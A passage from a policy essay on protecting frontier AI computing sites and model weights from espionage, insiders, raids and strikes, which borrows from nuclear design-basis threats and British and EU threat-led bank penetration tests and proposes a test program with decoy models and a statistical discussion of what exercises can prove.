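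They can also argue that the public should pay for defense against foreign powers, as it does for the navy. The commission took this position in 1967. It seems fair for missiles but is less persuasive for theft over a network. A navy can stop a ship before it reaches Florida, but no agency is similarly placed to stop a foreign hacker from reaching a private data center. If the company protects its model poorly, the government may not get a chance to defend it.

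The commission's other two reasons from 1967 are also somewhat weaker now. It thought companies could not predict enemy attacks over a plant's life, which was four decades for Turkey Point. A regulator can revise an AI threat statement every year or two, although the buildings will be harder to change. The NRC has also since found a way to share secret details with plant owners without a public hearing.

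The government could also take over the defense entirely. Some commenters wanted federal guards at nuclear plants, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it had no authority to provide them and thought the idea unwise. Each plant would have had two groups of employees under different commanders, both responsible for reactor safety in an attack. Federal security teams inside an AI cluster would create the same confusion, and might also see the company's most valuable secrets.

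### A duty to hold out

A compromise would require the operator to defeat attackers with specified abilities and hold out against them for a specified time. The government would commit to warning the operator, vetting staff in the most sensitive jobs and sending armed help. This extends the usual division of responsibility between operator and state by putting figures on each side's duties.

The facility must be able to delay attackers at least until federal help arrives. Suppose barriers and guards can delay a raiding party for 25 minutes after the alarm, but the nearest federal team needs 40. Both sides could keep their promises and the attackers would still get through 15 minutes before the team arrived. Someone would have to pay for stronger barriers or station the team closer.

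The same arithmetic applies to slow thefts. Suppose a limit on outgoing data forces a thief to take 30 days to copy a model. If an intelligence agency notices the theft on day 10, takes 14 days to clear a warning for release, and the operator needs two days to cut the connection, the copying stops on day 26. If clearing the warning takes 21 days, the operator cuts the connection on day 33, three days after the thief has finished. The government's commitment would therefore need a deadline for releasing warnings, which intelligence agencies might resist because a warning can reveal how they learned of the theft.

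A promise of help can also make the operator careless. Suppose the operator's own monitoring would catch 80 percent of thefts in time, and government warnings would independently arrive in time for half. Together they would catch 90 percent (1 − 0.2 × 0.5). If the operator then cut its monitoring until it caught only 60 percent, the combined figure would fall to 80 percent (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), the same as the operator had achieved alone. The regulator should therefore set the operator's duty as if no warning would come, unless the government has shown that it can deliver one.

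The NRC's experience with aircraft shows why such proof matters. In March 2006 it held a tabletop exercise with the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and the FBI, in which officials talked through an air attack on a nuclear plant. The exercise confirmed who was responsible for what, but it could not show whether a fighter jet would reach the plant in time.

| Kind of attack | The operator's duty | The government's commitment | Evidence that would settle whether the split works |
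|---|---|---|---|
| Remote espionage | Keep a stated team from copying a whole model for a stated number of days | Release warnings by a deadline | Timed break-ins at working sites, and secret records of how long past intruders went unnoticed |
| Insiders | Stop a stated number of accomplices | Vet the most trusted staff and recheck them | How many spies vetting has caught and missed in similar jobs |
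| Sabotage or raid | Detect tampering, and delay a stated team until help arrives | Trace suspect parts, and send a force of stated size within a stated time | Planted faults that staff must find, and surprise call-outs of the armed responders |
| Missile or drone strike | Preserve the models and restore a stated share of service by a deadline | Provide air defense, or admit that there is none | Outage and repair records from the Gulf sites, compared by building layout |

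The compromise looks strongest for espionage and insiders, where the operator controls most of the defenses and the government has information it could share. It is weaker for raids unless armed help is close. For missiles, it is mostly a government promise, and the operator can do little except limit the losses.

Cost would remain a problem even if both sides accepted their duties. The NRC may not consider cost when it sets the adequate level of protection, but it may when it requires more than that. In 1994 it treated vehicle barriers as going beyond adequate protection and weighed their costs against their benefits. Congress could draw the same line for AI. It could require a minimum defense against spies whatever the cost, and let the regulator consider cost when deciding whether to require protection from less likely attacks, such as an armed raid.

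The law would also have to cover cases where the government fails to keep its commitments. If an operator's guards held out for the full 25 minutes and no help came, fining the operator would be unfair, but exempting it would not protect the model. A better rule would require the operator to move its most valuable weights to another site if a drill showed that help could not arrive in time. This would give the operator a reason to complain about a slow response before an attack.

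## How an AI facility could be tested against its named threat

In a mock attack on a reactor, the referees can see who reached the target, but the most likely attack on an AI cluster is a quiet theft over the network that may last months and that the defenders may never discover. A test would also have to run for months, and almost nobody at the company could be told about it. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union already run tests of this kind.

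### Threat-led tests of banks

In a threat-led penetration test, testers attack a company's live systems while imitating a specific adversary, based on intelligence about it. British financial regulators have used these tests since 2014 in a program called CBEST, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The regulator requests the test and picks the important services to target. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the company then hires an accredited intelligence firm, which studies the company from the outside as an attacker would and writes scenarios based on real incidents. After the regulator comments on the scenarios, an accredited testing firm carries them out.

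Only a small control group of senior staff knows about the test, so the security team reacts as it would on an ordinary day. The control group can stop the test at any time. The testers try to capture "flags", such as access to a particular system. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg-up", information or access that lets them go on to the next stage.

The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a similar method, which national authorities may adopt for banks or other industries. An authority can also commission banking's closest equivalent to a DBT, a shared report on the threats to its country's financial sector, and ask the national intelligence agency to review it.

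The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for banks since January 2025, makes the tests compulsory for the most important financial firms. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), these include payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. DORA's rules closely follow TIBER-EU and override it where the two differ.

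| | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threat profile | An outside firm hired by the bank | An outside firm hired by the bank, sometimes starting from a national report |
| Who attacks | An accredited outside firm | An outside firm or the bank's own testers, with outsiders at least every third test under DORA |
| What is off limits | Actual destruction, and possibly physical attacks and attempts to overload systems | Unauthorized destruction, deliberate interruption of critical services, blackmail, and threatening or bribing employees |
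| How long it takes | About 14 weeks of testing, and 9 to 12 months in all | At least 12 weeks of active testing under DORA |

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The testers successfully used 469 tactics, an average of 36 per test. They often imitated capable state attackers, criminal groups and malicious insiders, but many of the weaknesses they exploited were ordinary, such as unpatched systems, passwords stored in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did not check who was calling. Some firms had trouble detecting data leaving their networks, which would be a serious fault at a site that holds model weights. The Bank does not report how many firms stopped the testers from reaching their goals.

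A CBEST or TIBER-EU test gives the bank a list of weaknesses, and the bank agrees with its regulator on how to fix them. Neither test has a pass or fail result, which suits a system where nobody has told the bank which attacker it must defeat. A DBT specifies the attacker, so a test based on one can have a pass criterion.

### A test program for an AI cluster

The program below is an illustration based on the specimen threat statement, and its figures are invented. Each site would go through all four parts every three years, the usual interval under TIBER-EU. The government's DBT would replace the threat profile that a bank buys for a TIBER-EU test, and testers with clearances would adapt the DBT to the site.

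| Part | What happens | The site passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intrusion | Testers spend at least 12 weeks trying to copy a decoy model | Defenders cut them off before half the decoy has left, and the testers never get a readable copy |
| Insider trial | Cooperating employees help the testers, as many as the DBT has corrupt insiders | Colleagues or automatic controls stop them before any of the decoy leaves, and security staff trace the attempt to the right accounts within a week |
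| Armed entry | Mock attackers try to carry off a decoy drive or attach a device to the machines | No drive leaves, no device stays attached, and the defense holds for longer than outside help takes to arrive |
| Sabotage and loss of power | Referees declare equipment destroyed and hide harmless changes in copies of checkpoints | Staff find every change before anyone uses the copy, and show that they could restore service within 30 days |

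The decoy should be as large as a real model and protected by the same controls, but contain only random numbers, so that losing it harms nobody. It needs its own copy of the weight enclave, the isolated part of the network that Thiergart and colleagues propose for weights, because testers who broke into the real enclave could reach the real model. The referees also need their own record of outgoing traffic. If they relied on the defenders' logs, a theft that the defenders missed would be scored as a pass.

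A slow outgoing connection makes the remote test harder to judge. At 6.2 megabits per second, copying a 2-terabyte decoy takes about 30 days, so the defenders have to act by the halfway mark on day 15. At half a megabit per second, less than a quarter of the decoy could leave in 12 weeks, and the site would pass even if its security team noticed nothing. The referees could fix this by crediting the testers with four months of copying before the test begins. The testers would then reach the halfway mark on about day 65.

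The insider trial could follow the example of British banks, which already lend testers real user accounts and devices and sometimes involve staff. An AI company could ask for volunteers and promise in writing not to punish them. The regulator should choose which jobs the volunteers hold, because a company might otherwise offer people with little access. The trial also needs enough volunteers. If the DBT assumes three corrupt custodians, a trial with one volunteer would not test the rule that sends four custodians to every repair.

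The trial cannot show how many employees would accept a real bribe. TIBER-EU bars testers from offering one, and an AI regulator should do the same. The trial therefore begins as if the recruitment had already succeeded.

Bank tests offer little guidance on armed entry, so an AI facility's test would borrow laser training weapons and referees from the nuclear exercises. The referees should time the outside responders on a different day, so that police with loaded guns don't arrive in the middle of a mock fight. The referees can then compare the police response time with how long the barriers and guards delayed the attackers.

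A sabotage drill would have to simulate the damage, because nobody would cut the power to a working cluster for a month as a test. It could begin where CBEST testers may stop, at a position from which they could do damage. The referees would declare certain transformers lost, count the site's spares, and time the staff as they replaced one transformer. If that took four days and the DBT attackers could destroy six transformers, one crew would need 24 days to replace them all, provided that the site had six spares.

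The specimen also covers supply-chain tampering and combined attacks. To test for tampering, referees could put a harmless marked part in a routine delivery and see whether anyone notices. At least once in each cycle, the volunteers should work with the remote testers, because an intruder and an insider working together may get past controls that would stop either alone.

### What a few exercises can prove

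Suppose a site wins two exercises out of two. Its failure rate, the share of such attacks that it would lose, might be close to zero, but it might also be very high. A site that lost 78 percent of attacks would still win two in a row about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). Statisticians therefore put the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate at about 78 percent. After *n* wins and no losses, the bound is:

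upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Exercises, all won | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |

A site would have to win 29 exercises in a row to show that it would lose fewer than one attack in ten. At one exercise every three years, the last would come 84 years after the first. The formula also assumes that the exercises are independent and that the site and the attackers stay the same, but over that period the operator would replace most of its equipment many times and the government would keep revising the DBT.

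Pooling results from many sites helps somewhat. In 2025 the NRC rated two of 33 exercises ineffective, or 6 percent, with an upper bound of about 18 percent. The pooled rate describes the average nuclear site and could hide one that is much worse. Frontier AI clusters are also far fewer than reactors and probably differ more from one another.

The figures are better for small tests that staff can repeat easily. Referees could hide 29 harmless changes in checkpoint copies in a year. If staff found all of them, the chance of missing another change of the same kind would probably be below 10 percent. They could test the alarms on outgoing data in the same way. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* similarly calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" that should supplement a firm's own continuous testing. But good results on the parts do not prove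 that the whole defense works, because people may miss a warning during a real attack that they would catch in a drill.

Exercises are much better at finding faults. A single loss proves that a weakness exists, and the testers can usually explain how they got through. If each exercise has an even chance of exposing a particular fault, two exercises have a 75 percent chance of finding it and three have about an 88 percent chance. The operator can then fix the fault and invite the testers back to try the same route, without waiting three years.

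If every failed test led to a large fine, operators would fight over the rules and press for easy scenarios. A regulator would do better to set a deadline for repairing the fault, retest it, and fine the operator if the repair was late or did not work. A site that kept failing, or that could not fix a serious fault quickly, should have to move its most valuable weights elsewhere.

### The limits of imitating a state

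No test team can match the attacker in the SL5 draft, who has about 1,000 experts and several years. The EU rules require an outside team to have at least three testers. Three testers working for 12 weeks provide 36 person-weeks of work, while 1,000 experts working for two years provide 104,000, nearly 2,900 times as much. Real test teams may be larger, but no realistic budget would close that gap. A state may also have secret tools that its intelligence agencies would not risk revealing in an exercise.

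Testers can imitate what a secret tool would achieve without having the tool. The referees assume that the first barrier has failed and give the testers the access that a state might have gained. The Bank of England notes that simulating attackers who already have high privileges is useful because defenses may be thinner inside a network than at its edge. A regulator could require every AI site to pass at least one test that starts inside the network. The test would show how well the site limits the damage from a break-in, but not how often a state would succeed in breaking in. It also can't cover a tool that blinds the monitoring system unless the referees think to switch that system off.

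How long testers can imitate a patient intruder depends partly on their budget. Most of the cost of a long test is skilled labor, but testers could leave a harmless marker on a server for a year with almost no further work. If nobody found it, a patient intruder could probably hide there too. At the end of a CBEST assessment, the testers also give their opinion of what they could have done with more time and resources, which is only a judgment but is informed by their recent work inside the network.

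Tests on live systems can crash them or damage data, and interrupting a large training run is expensive. If a cluster has 100,000 accelerators that cost $2 an hour each, a crash that loses one hour of work and takes five hours to recover from would cost $1.2 million. Testing a copy of the system would be safer, but the copy may lack the forgotten accounts and hurried changes that real intruders look for.

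The risk to a training run seems manageable because saved checkpoints limit the loss. The less disruptive tests could run on the live network, with the control group ready to stop them, while the disruptive drills wait for a gap between training runs. A company whose training run could not withstand a supervised test would also have reason to worry about a real intruder.

A harder problem is that an operator running the test is checking itself. Even in CBEST, each bank selects and pays its own testers, who may want to be hired again. The Bank of England therefore expects testers to report a bank that leaves weak systems out, warns its security team about the test or presses for a favorable report. It also encourages banks to change testers between assessments and looks more closely at banks that do not. These rules help, but a tester who reports a client may lose other clients as well.

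Self-assessment is weaker still. In 2025 the financial firms scored their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. The scores may be accurate, but a regulator learns little from a measure on which everyone scores above target.

An AI regulator could choose the testers from an accredited list and charge the operator. Government testers, whom Mitch and colleagues include in their strictest model, would have no clients to please and would know more about foreign intelligence services. Either arrangement would be more independent than the NRC's new system, under which plants will eventually run their own exercises. The testers would learn how to get into the site, so their reports would need at least as much protection as the DBT.

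### Outside tests of AI developers so far

As of December 2026, no government or independent tester was publicly known to have reported results from a security test of an AI developer's computing site. Government tests of AI models and the audits promised in the White House accord do not fill this gap, because they mainly concern how models behave.

Some tests have probably taken place in private. Large technology companies commonly hire outsiders to attack their networks, and neither the company nor the testers have much reason to publish the results. Mitch and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the government expand AI developers' access to its own penetration testing, which would be voluntary and need no new regulator. If a developer accepted such a test now, the government would learn which parts of the program above are practical before making any compulsory.

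Publishing the results would be harder than it is in banking. The Bank of England can describe common weaknesses across 13 firms without revealing which firm had which. There are only a few frontier developers, so readers might easily guess which one had a given weakness. The regulator could wait until a weakness was fixed everywhere before describing it in public, and give the full results to congressional staff with security clearances in the meantime.
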